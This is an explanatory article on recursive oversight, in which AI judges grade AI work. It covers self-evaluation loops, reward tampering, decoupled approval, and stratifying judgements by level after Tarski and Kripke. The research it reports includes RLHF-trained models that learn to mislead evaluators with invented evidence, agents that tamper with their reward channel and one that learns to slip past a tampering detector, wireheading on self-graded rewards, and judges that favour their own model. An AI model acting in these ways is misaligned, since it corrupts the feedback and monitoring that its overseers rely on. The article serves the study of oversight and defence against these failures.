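# Self-evaluation loops in recursive oversight and how judging levels can be kept separate

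## How AI systems came to judge AI systems

Recursive oversight is the use of AI systems to help judge the work of other AI systems. Modern models learn in large part from judgements of their output. Developers began using models to make some of these judgements because people cannot supply enough good ones. Models write far more than anyone can read, and some of it is too hard for people to judge even with unlimited time. The judging model is often closely related to the model it judges. It may be an earlier version, an identical copy, or the same network with a different instruction. It may therefore share the faults it is meant to find, and in some arrangements a judgement indirectly depends on itself.

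### From a preference to a trained model

Reinforcement learning gives a system a numerical reward after it acts and adjusts the system to increase that reward. In games, the score can serve as the reward, but a helpful answer or a good backflip has no built-in score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's choices instead. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict their picks, and its predictions served as the reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

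Language models can learn the same way, and a small invented case shows the steps. Someone asks a model why bread dough rises. The model writes two answers: A, that yeast gives off gas, and B, that flour swells when wet. A person reads both and prefers A. A separate network, the reward model, gives each answer a score, r(A) and r(B), and the scores imply a probability for the person's choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

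If the reward model initially scores A at 1 and B at 2, the formula gives A a 27% chance of being picked. The person picked A, so the prediction was poor. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice, here about 1.31, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it. With scores of 3 and 1, A's chance rises to 88% and the penalty falls to 0.13. Only the gap between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read, and the developers train the language model to write answers that score well.

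In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors and trained a reward model on comparisons covering some 33,000 prompts. Human raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In the last step of this method, the reward model scores the answers, and no person reads them. Even in the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The method therefore used an AI judge from the start, though a simple one trained directly on human choices.

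### What people miss

This approach depends on a person being able to pick the better answer, which is too hard for some tasks. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) noted in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the output may be highly technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a corporate network, or that its effects may come late, like those of a new gene in an ecosystem. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called such tasks "beyond human scale". One of their examples was economic policy, which a person could judge by watching growth for several years, but that is too slow to provide feedback for training.

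People also miss things on much smaller jobs. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill helped, but the seven participants who called themselves advanced still fixed only 57%.

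Training can make a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. With one version of the training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%, while the model's accuracy barely changed. On programming problems, where evaluators had ten minutes each, that share rose by 18 percentage points.

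These were small models and the evaluators had limited time, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The mechanism applies more widely, because training rewards any answer the judge approves, including one with a mistake the judge overlooked. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the same in research written by AI agents, with the surviving errors concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

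### The bet that judging is easier than doing

Judges are usually expected to keep up with more capable authors because, as Leike and colleagues openly assumed, for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They drew an analogy with a problem from the theory of computation, in which finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an extremely long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to the work of searching, since a checker can always find a solution by testing one candidate after another, and checking a proposed solution avoids that search.

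In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after several independent programs had checked it. Human experts vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is much shorter than the proof, to make sure that it meant what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

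Most work has no such checker. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that without one, the judge can only estimate quality, and choosing by that estimate improves the average output without guaranteeing any particular one. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are harmless, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, which anyone can do. Fuzzy tasks are worrying when human judgement of them is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues put many research tasks in that group.

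Leike and colleagues acknowledged an exception. If the output is a bare yes or no, judging it means answering the question oneself, so judging is no easier than answering. They proposed asking for an explanation as well, since an explanation is usually easier to assess than to produce. The experiment by Wen and colleagues makes that remedy look less reliable. Its evaluators saw an argument alongside each answer, but the trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. An explanation that gives a judge more to check can also help the model persuade the judge.

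Research on language models mostly supports the assumption that judging an output is easier than producing it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes easier verification as the recurring finding of a large literature, but cites one result in which models were better at writing assertions to test a program than at telling which assertions were correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points to models that prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own but cannot match them. This is encouraging for supervising a strong model with a weaker one, but it describes the judge's preferences only on average, and a model trained on the judge's verdicts will push towards the cases where those preferences are wrong.

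### Three proposals for helping the judge

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three related schemes for judging work that a person cannot judge unaided. In one of them, Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modelling, a person judges each new agent with the help of agents trained earlier. The helpers might summarise a long document or check one aspect of it, and the person's verdicts then train the new agent. Although the scheme describes agents trained in succession, Leike and colleagues added that in practice they "may share model parameters or even be copies".

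*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of debate in which two models each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, relying on the debaters to find flaws in each other's case. To save human time, a model that predicts the person's decision could judge most of the debates.

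Amplification gives a person several copies of the model under training. The person breaks a question into parts, the copies answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns from the combined result, much as it would have learned from the person alone. Copies of the model therefore help set the standard for its training.

### A paper and its reviewer

In one example from Leike and colleagues, a writer agent runs experiments and produces a research paper. A reviewer agent then checks whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately, and recommends acceptance or rejection.

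The writer, here called the *author*, is the model instance whose output is being judged. The *judge* is the person, model, or person helped by a model that gives the verdict. One network can fill both roles. If an editor reads a reviewer's report before deciding on a paper, the judge is the editor with that help. The *verdict* is the resulting score, preference, or accept-or-reject decision. A *level* is a position in an order of judging in which each judgement concerns only things below it. The paper is at the bottom, the review is one level up, and a grade for the quality of the review is one level above that.

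A system of this kind exists. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, built The AI Scientist, which comes up with ideas, runs the experiments, writes the paper and then reviews it. The reviewing part produces five reviews and a final decision based on them. Tested on real conference submissions, it matched human reviewers on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers: 66% to 69%, against 66% for people. The errors ran in opposite directions, however. The automated reviewer accepted 45% to 52% of the papers that the conference had turned down, where the figure for human reviewers was 17%. It wrongly rejected far fewer good ones. (The human figures come from a different set of submissions, so the comparison is rough.)

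Yamada and colleagues then used this reviewer to measure progress in the system's own papers, and found that newer underlying models wrote better ones. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, but the finding depends on the reviewer's accuracy, and the reviewer is part of the system being tested. The team also sought outside review by sending three papers to a workshop with a 70% acceptance rate, where human reviewers scored one of them above the acceptance threshold.

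If an AI reviewer is a copy of the system that wrote a paper, it may well miss the same mistakes. For example, the writer might have tuned its method on the data it later used for testing because nothing in its training marked this as a mistake, and the copy had the same training. A different network can also be too close to the writer if it learned to review from the writer's reviews, because its standards then came from the writer. In both cases, the reviewer's approval is worth something, since a second reading can catch a slip in the first, but it is worth less than an unrelated reviewer's approval. How much less depends on which errors the writer and reviewer have in common.

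Early measurements differ on how much AI judges' favouritism towards their own models matters. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents each reviewed all 117 papers that the three had written. Codex gave every agent's papers the lowest marks and Kimi Code gave them the highest, but Kimi Code did not give its own papers its highest marks. Favouritism had a small effect compared with differences in severity. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as office colleagues, three of five AI judges were more lenient towards their own model. Relative to the other judges on the same runs, each caught 24 to 33 percentage points fewer of its own model's failures than of other models' failures. The first study compared average marks, while the second compared missed failures. A judge could look fair on the first measure and do badly on the second, which matters more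 for oversight.

Using an unrelated model as the reviewer helps less than one might hope. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature*-family journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. But the AI reviewers, built on models from three companies, repeated one another's points far more than the human reviewers did. A panel of good AI reviewers may therefore provide fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

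Some developers no longer use separate models to produce outputs and to judge them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it has stopped training a conventional reward model for tasks that have no simple check. Instead, the network being trained judges its own outputs, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations, and training improves both its writing and its judging.

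Research on AI judges has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classed 318 of them under self-evaluation, 82% of which were posted in 2026. Neither figure can be taken at face value, because the collection is a sample, one person did the classifying, and a supplementary search favoured recent work and targeted self-evaluation papers. About one in seven of the papers added by that search were off topic. The self-evaluation category is also broad, covering reward models, test suites and proof checkers as well as models that grade their own work. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers, a person still audits the results, and the survey found very few systems that revise their own standard of success without anyone checking.

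## What a self-evaluation loop is, and four arrangements that go by the name

In the broad sense, a self-evaluation loop is any arrangement in which a verdict depends, directly or through other steps, on itself or on the system it rates. This includes four arrangements that people call "self-evaluation": a model that scores its own essay, an agent that edits the file holding its scores, a model that learns from grades it gave itself, and a model whose judge is a copy of it. In most of these, the verdict depends on the system being rated, not on itself. They go wrong for different reasons, and a repair for one may not help another.

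### Drawing what depends on what

A diagram can show the difference between ordinary review and self-grading. Each dot stands for something that bears on a judgement, such as the author's output, the judge's instructions or the verdict. An arrow runs from one dot to another wherever the second depends on the first. In an ordinary review, arrows run from the paper and the reviewer to the verdict, and none lead out of it. A verdict is self-grading in the strict sense if it lies on a cycle, which is a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point.

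Each dot has to stand for one thing at one time, so a model before a training step and the same model afterwards get two dots. Otherwise the diagram of anything that learns would contain a cycle, including that of a student who reads the comments on one essay before writing the next.

In a loop of *content*, a verdict is partly about itself. Suppose a judge checks a report for accuracy, and the report predicts the judge's verdict. The verdict then depends on whether the prediction is true, which in turn depends on the verdict.

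In a loop of *cause*, the act being judged changes the process that judges it. For example, an assistant might overwrite the file where its user records satisfaction. The act then affects the verdict both as the thing being judged and through the altered file, but both effects run forward in time. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem with diagrams that allow no cycles. Tampering appears in these diagrams as an extra path from an action, through the reward function, to a later reward.

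In a *training* loop, a model's verdicts update its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and the new weights produce its later verdicts. Each verdict therefore affects later ones but not itself. DeepSeek's network, which judges its own outputs as it trains, is an example.

In the loop of *identity*, author and judge are instances of one model. Its structure is a fork rather than a loop, because the same weights produce both the output and the verdict. The harm comes from correlated error. Suppose 10 papers in 100 have a serious flaw. An unrelated reviewer who misses a fifth of such flaws passes 2 of the 10, while a copy with the author's blind spots might pass 8. The copy still gives a definite answer to a definite question, and a less closely related judge would give a better one. In the recursive reward modelling of Leike and colleagues, even a helper that is a copy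 of the agent has a different task. Measurements of a model's favouritism towards its own output also need care, since Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that only 51% of earlier examples remained statistically significant once they allowed for the judge's general quality.

An arrangement without a cycle can still produce worthless verdicts. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives a deliberately silly example from search engines, in which evaluators define the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. BM25 then earns a perfect score however bad its results are, because it is both author and judge and so shares every error with itself. A search system that consults its own judge before choosing its results comes close to this.

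In the strict case, a better judge may not help, because a cycle can leave no single answer to find. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, studied systems of equations in which each quantity may depend on others. If the dependencies contain no cycle, the equations have a unique solution. With a cycle, they may have no solution or several. F. Robert's stronger result for yes-or-no quantities, described in *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network* (2020), is that a network without cycles has one stable state and reaches it quickly from any starting state. A chain of accept-or-reject judgements without cycles therefore settles, whatever provisional verdicts it starts with.

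### A verdict that is about itself

Let *x* stand for everything the judge considers apart from its own verdict, *v* for the verdict, and *J* for the rule that turns the evidence into a verdict. An ordinary judgement has the form v = J(x). In a content loop it becomes

$$v = J(x, v)$$

A solution is a fixed point, a verdict that the rule returns unchanged when given that verdict as input. Even a perfectly competent judge may face no solution or more than one, because the number of fixed points depends on the rule and the evidence.

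Take a judge who accepts a report if and only if every statement in it is true. The report is accurate throughout, and its last line reads "the judge will accept this report". If the judge accepts, the line is true and acceptance was correct. If the judge rejects, the line is false and rejection was correct. Both verdicts satisfy the rule, so something other than the report must decide between them, perhaps a habit of leniency. An auditor applying the same rule would confirm whichever verdict the judge gave. (If the report contains an unrelated falsehood, only rejection is consistent. The loop matters only where the rest of the report is good.)

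If the last line instead reads "the judge will reject this report", no verdict works. Accepting the report makes the line false, so the judge should reject it, but rejecting it makes the line true, so the judge should accept it. This is similar to the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". A judge who must answer yes or no will break the rule either way, and one who keeps reconsidering will never reach a final verdict.

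Richard (2015), in *Fixed points and connections between positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks*, gives two theorems that explain the contrast. An arrow is positive if a yes at its start favours a yes at its end, and negative if it favours a no. A cycle is positive if it contains an even number of negative arrows, and negative otherwise. The theorems show that a network can have rival solutions (more than one fixed point) only if it contains a positive cycle, and no solution (no fixed point) only if it contains a negative one, though neither kind of cycle guarantees the corresponding problem.

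A cycle can be positive even when all its arrows are negative. Suppose two judges each accept a paper exactly when the other rejects it. Both arrows are negative, so the cycle is positive and has two stable outcomes. In each, one judge accepts and the other rejects, and nothing about the paper determines which judge accepts.

The case with no solution gains one if acceptance can be a matter of probability. If *p* is the chance of acceptance and the rule reverses whatever the text predicts, then p = 1 − p, so p = 1/2. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) works this out for computer programs that can consult an oracle, a device that answers questions about programs, including those that consult it. A program can query the oracle on whether its own chance of returning 1 is above or below one half, then return 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if it is "below". If the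 chance were above one half, the oracle would have to answer "above" every time, and the program would never return 1. A chance below one half leads to a similar contradiction. At exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, and if it gives each answer half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, as required.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) builds on their construction and notes that a suitable oracle is "limit computable", meaning that a program can approach the oracle's answers through successive guesses but cannot detect when it has reached them.

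This helps a judge only a little. A score of 1/2 normally means that the evidence is balanced, but here it means that no firmer answer is consistent, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone. Probabilities also make the opposite case worse, where the text predicts acceptance and the judge goes along with the prediction. The equation is then p = p, which every probability satisfies.

Many practical scores mix outside evidence with an existing opinion. Let *q* be the true quality of a piece of work and *a* the weight that the judge gives to it, with the rest of the weight on the verdict itself:

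$$v = aq + (1-a)v$$

Subtracting (1 − a)v from both sides leaves av = aq. If *a* is above 0, the only solution is v = q, so even a 1% weight on true quality is enough to determine the score. If *a* is 0, the original equation becomes v = v, which any score satisfies. A content loop can therefore be harmless if some independent evidence enters it.

That reassurance depends on the judge solving the equation exactly. In an arrangement closer to training, the judge repeatedly updates an earlier score. With a = 0.1, a true quality of 0.4 and a starting score of 0.9, the score is still about 0.57 after ten rounds, because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error. A slight bias is worse because it leaves a permanent error. If the judge adds 0.02 to its earlier score every time it consults it, the score settles at 0.58, an error nine times the size of the bias. In general, a bias *b*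 produces a lasting error of b(1 − a)/a, so the less outside evidence there is, the more the loop magnifies the judge's bias in its own favor.

With no outside evidence, even a tiny upward bias eventually pushes the score to the top of the scale. Africa and Ting (2025) found a similar result in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* when they used a small model's grades for its own summaries as its training reward. The reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05.

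Bongers and colleagues point out that equations with cycles can describe a changing system once it has come to rest. If training continues until a model's verdicts stop changing, the final verdicts satisfy an equation of the form v = J(x, v), although no verdict was ever about itself. The training arrangement can then have several resting points, and the starting weights determine which one it reaches. This weakens the claim that only the content loop is self-grading, but the training arrangement is still a different problem in practice, because fresh evidence can interrupt it at any step.

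### When the judged act changes the judge

In reinforcement learning, the causal arrangement is called *reward tampering*. Everitt and colleagues define it as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. They distinguish it from gaming a reward function, where the agent finds behaviour that the function wrongly scores highly. A cleaning robot rewarded for clean-looking floors games the reward if it hides dirt under a rug, and tampers if it rewrites the scoring program. Leike and colleagues noted that a more accurate reward model reduces gaming, but tampering may call for more secure software and hardware.

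Everitt and colleagues use a small grid to illustrate tampering. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the user wants diamonds. The reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, but the user corrects it if the agent passes by. Two squares on the grid switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

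One remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function, so that a plan to change the function earns no extra reward. But if the agent considers how a corrected reward function would change its later behaviour, its best plan is to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. An agent that ignores this change in its behaviour accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, described the practical difficulty in the Alignment Newsletter. Ideally, an assistant would ask its user before rewriting the satisfaction file, but nobody can approve every action in advance. In ordinary training, the feedback arrives after the action, when the file may already be corrupt.

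Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a way round this. The supervisor gives *approval*, a score for how good an action would be with all its later consequences taken into account. The agent therefore needs to maximise only the approval for its next action and has no reason to prepare future opportunities to tamper. *Decoupling* means that the supervisor scores a separately chosen action instead of the one the agent takes. Each step of the algorithm runs as follows:

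1. The agent observes the current state *s*.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy π, the probabilities with which it currently chooses actions. One is the action *a* that it will take, and the other is the query *k*.
3. It takes action *a*, which leads to a new state *s′* and may corrupt the feedback channel.
4. The supervisor scores the query *k*. The agent receives that score δ(s, k) plus any corruption c(s′).
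5. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ according to the score for *k*:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,[\delta(s,k) + c(s')]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here α is the size of the adjustment, and the last term is the direction that makes *k* more likely.

Suppose an assistant currently sorts its user's mail half the time and edits its score file the other half. The supervisor gives sorting 1 point and editing 0, but an edit adds 10 to whatever score arrives on that step. In ordinary training, sorting earns 1 and editing earns 10, so the assistant learns to edit. With decoupling, the assistant edits the file on half the steps no matter which action the query concerns, so tampering adds an average of 5 points to the scores for both actions. Sorting then averages 6 points and editing 5, which is the same one-point lead sorting would have without tampering.

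The proof generalises this. Because *a* and *k* are drawn independently, the expected effect of the corruption is its average size multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). That second average is always zero because probabilities add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The corruption therefore cancels on average, leaving only the supervisor's approval. The supervisor does not have to recognise tampering, as long as the approval score does not favour it.

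Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, and an agent can change the score by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
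| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, supplied outside the simulated world | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and looking only one step ahead. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. In a second version with a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector results are more worrying. The detector had caught every tampering episode by an agent it had not seen before, but an agent that trained against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

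These results cover a narrow kind of tampering. *REALab* (2020), which introduced the purpose-built simulated world, acknowledges that it offers far fewer ways to tamper than the real world. A network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval, so the experiment did not test whether people could. People would also have to judge actions whose results they never see. Shah noted that the simulation resets after each episode, which undoes any damage. Decoupling keeps training from reinforcing tampering but does not reverse it, and one permanent change to the scoring program could be enough to defeat the method.

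The proof also assumes that the corruption is the same whichever action the supervisor scores. Uesato and colleagues thought this too strong for many real settings and gave the example of "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the scores only for queries about themselves. Persuasive text breaks the assumption more directly. A judge has to read an answer to score it, so if the wording sways the judge, the corruption depends on which answer is scored, and independent draws cannot cancel it. Decoupled approval therefore offers some protection against an agent that edits its score file, but little against one that writes misleading answers.

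Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later kept the approval and the short horizon in Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which they tested in settings that included simulated sensor tampering. An accompanying explanation, *MONA*, stresses that the evaluator must score how promising an action looks, without checking what happens afterwards. The action's real consequences therefore cannot affect its score. David Lindner, one of the method's developers, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent could still have an incentive to win approval by bad means within a single step.

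### Hard cases

A content loop can arise when a student marks their own exam and the marking itself earns points. The answers are worth up to 90 points, and the student earns another 10 for writing down the correct total for the whole exam. Suppose the answers earn 70. If the student writes 80, both outcomes are consistent, because awarding the 10 points makes the total 80 and the student right, while withholding them makes the total 70 and the student wrong. If the student writes 70, neither outcome is consistent, because awarding the points makes the student wrong and withholding them makes the student right. The loop does not come from the student being both author and judge, since a stranger who had to work out the final mark would face the same puzzle. It disappears if the 10 points reward a correct total for the answers alone.

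A judge can rate a summary of its own past verdicts without circularity, because those verdicts are complete and the new one is not among them. A cycle appears if the summary is a running average that includes the verdict now due. Suppose nine earlier verdicts average 0.8 and the judge reports the average of all ten. The only solution is 0.8. This is the earlier formula with a = 0.9 and the average of the judge's past verdicts in place of true quality. The verdict is unique but may still be wrong, because it is only as well *grounded* as the earlier nine. To be grounded, those must ultimately rest on evidence other than the judge's own verdicts.

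Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested a judge that could read its own verdict history, the full text of the work and the latest change. An AI agent made repeated changes towards an open-ended goal, and simulated users, whom the agent could not reach, were used to measure whether each change had helped. Of the changes the judge accepted, 44% had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The same judge made no false acceptances on a task where it could tell from the text whether the work had succeeded. The pilot did not vary the history separately, so the history may have done some harm, but the contrast between the tasks suggests that the main problem was missing evidence about outcomes.

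When a later version of a model rates an earlier version's output, that output is already complete, so there is usually no content loop. A loop can still arise if the output makes a claim about the later verdict, such as "my successor will approve this report". The truth of that claim depends on the successor's verdict, so a successor that rates the report for accuracy is back at v = J(x, v). The later version may also have inherited its predecessor's blind spots, which is the problem of identity. If its ratings then help to train a third version, the training arrangement applies as well.

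## Ordering judgements so that none judges itself

*Stratification* is a rule that would prevent content loops by keeping every verdict out of its own subject matter. It assigns each judgement to a level and lets it judge only lower levels. The idea comes from logic, where it was used to deal with problems caused by the word "true".

### The liar and Tarski's levels

Let L be the name of the sentence "L is not true". One principle about truth is enough to cause a paradox: a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes. "Snow is white", for instance, is true if and only if snow is white. Applied to L, the principle works out as follows:

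1. Suppose L is true. Then things are as L describes, so L is not true.
2. Suppose L is not true. That is just what L describes, so L is true.
3. L must be either true or not true, and in either case it turns out to be both.

In standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so one paradoxical sentence can make every sentence in the language provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives the example "either this sentence is not true or 1 = 0", which leads, by much the same steps, to a proof that 1 = 0. The paradox can also arise without a sentence about itself. If Max's only claim is that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes's only claim is that Max's is not true, the same contradiction follows.

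In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski avoided the liar paradox by separating languages. Language 0 has no word for the truth of its own sentences. Language 1 contains all of language 0 and adds a word, true₁, that applies only to the sentences of language 0. Language 2 adds true₂ for the sentences of language 1, and so on. Rebuilding the liar sentence in this system gives a sentence M, "M is not true₁". Because M contains the word true₁, it belongs to language 1, which true₁ does not cover. M is therefore not true₁, which makes it true₂. This is not a contradiction, because true₁ and true₂ are different words.

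The levels have drawbacks. Even "it is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" needs two different words for "true". The phrase "true at some level" would bring the paradox back, so a defender of the hierarchy has to explain why nobody may define it.

In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), the philosopher Saul Kripke made the more practical objection that speakers often cannot know which level they need. In his example, John Dean asserts that everything Richard Nixon said about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's claim. Under fixed levels, each claim would have to stand above the other, which is impossible. Yet the facts can settle both. If Dean said at least one other thing about Watergate that was true, Nixon's claim is false, and if everything else Nixon said about it was also false, Dean's claim is true.

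### Kripke's single language

Kripke kept a single word "true" and allowed some sentences to have no truth value. His construction follows how someone might learn the word. The learner already understands the rest of the language, and may call a sentence true whenever she would assert it and false whenever she would deny it. At stage 0, sentences without the word "true" have their ordinary values, and the word does not yet apply to anything. At stage 1, it applies to every sentence that was true at stage 0, at stage 2 to every sentence that was true at stage 1, and so on.

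Later stages can add values but never change existing ones. Since the language has a fixed set of sentences, the process eventually reaches a stage that adds nothing, though this may take infinitely many steps. That stage is a fixed point. A sentence is *grounded* if it has a value there, and its level is the first stage at which it gets one.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Later stages | Values possible in some fixed point |
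|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "'Snow is white' is true" | none | true | true | true |
| B: "B is true" | none | none | none | true or false |
| L: "L is not true" | none | none | none | none |

A gets its value at stage 1 because "snow is white" was already true at stage 0. B could be true at stage 1 only if it had been true at stage 0, which it was not, so it never gets a value. Neither does L. The two differ if someone assigns them values before the process starts. B keeps whichever value it is given, but if L is assigned true, the next stage makes it false, so no fixed point can give it a value. Kripke reserved the word "paradoxical" for sentences like L. B corresponds to the report whose last line predicts its own acceptance, and L to the one that predicts its own rejection.

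In this process, the levels of Dean's and Nixon's claims depend on what the two men actually said, and nobody has to assign them beforehand. If Dean's true statement was an ordinary one, of level 0, Nixon's claim becomes false at stage 1. If Nixon's other statements were ordinary falsehoods, Dean's claim then becomes true at stage 2. Other facts could reverse the order or leave both claims without a truth value.

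Kripke's language still cannot express everything about itself. L never becomes true, but the language cannot state this fact, because its sentence "L is not true" is L itself and has no truth value. Stating this fact requires a richer language outside the first, a need Kripke called the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy".

Formal theories arranged in a fixed order can refer to themselves in limited ways. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, studied families of theories, each a set of axioms that a computer program can list. A theory's code is a number that identifies its program. Under mild assumptions, a theory that contains statements of both its own truth and its own exact code is untrue, and Alexander built families in which each theory contains only one of the two. In one family, every theory contains the codes of all the theories, including its own, but statements of truth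 only for lower theories. In another, every theory contains statements of its own truth and that of lower theories, but exact codes only for the lower ones.

The order in these families is *well-founded*, meaning that every descending chain ends. Without that property, both arrangements fail once the theories include some basic facts about computable ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite. If the theories leave those facts out, some orders with endless descending chains work, though the proof gives no example. A complete ban on self-judgement may therefore be stricter than consistency requires, at least for idealised theories that are free of mistakes.

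### A rank for every judgement

Tarski and Kripke were writing about truth, and applying their work to reviewers is an analogy, with verdicts in place of sentences about truth. Give every judgement *j* a whole number ρ(j), its rank, and require that

$$\text{if } j \text{ draws on } k, \text{ then } \rho(k) < \rho(j)$$

Here *j* draws on *k* if the verdict of *k* is part of the evidence for *j* or part of what *j* is about. A judgement of rank 3 can draw on one of rank 2, which can draw on one of rank 1, and the chain stops at rank 0 because there is no lower rank. Judgements of rank 0 draw on no verdicts, only on things such as the text of a paper or the result of a test, so every verdict is grounded. The equation v = J(x, v) cannot arise because no verdict is among its own inputs, and the judges can work upwards from rank 0, settling each verdict once.

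A finite set of judgements can be ranked exactly when it contains no cycles, because each judgement's rank can be the length of the longest chain below it. For an endless series, banning cycles isn't enough. Suppose each reviewer approves a paper if and only if the next reviewer will approve it. No verdict depends on itself, but the verdicts can't be ranked because the ranks would have to fall for ever. "Everyone approves" and "everyone rejects" both fit the rule, and nothing about the paper determines which occurs. Kripke mentions the same arrangement for sentences, each of which ascribes truth to the next.

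Ranks can measure different things. The natural measure is task difficulty in recursive reward modelling, argument depth in debate, and computing budget in amplification. Designers can also choose when to fix the ranks. A Tarski-style scheme might put reviews at rank 1 and grades of reviews at rank 2 before any work begins. This is easy to enforce, but it doesn't allow two AI reviewers to audit each other's whole output, audits included. Like Dean and Nixon, each would have to rank above the other, so one of them has to leave part of the other's output out of its audit.

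A scheme like Kripke's would record what each judgement drew on and work out the ranks afterwards. If the second reviewer claims that all the first reviewer's reports are faulty, a single report that passes an independent test refutes the claim, and that result may settle other claims in turn. However, some judgements may end without a verdict, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones.

### Free text and shared weights

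Tarski could keep the liar out of language 0 by leaving out the word "true". Deleting the word "verdict" would not be enough for a model judge, because it reads ordinary prose, which can mention its verdict in many other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Charles Parsons, in which someone writes on a blackboard "the only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" and happens to be in room 101. A paper could likewise contain the line "the lowest score in today's batch is a mistake", and whether that line refers to the paper's own score depends on the other scores. Kripke concluded that no test of a sentence's form or meaning can identify beforehand which sentences will lead to paradox.

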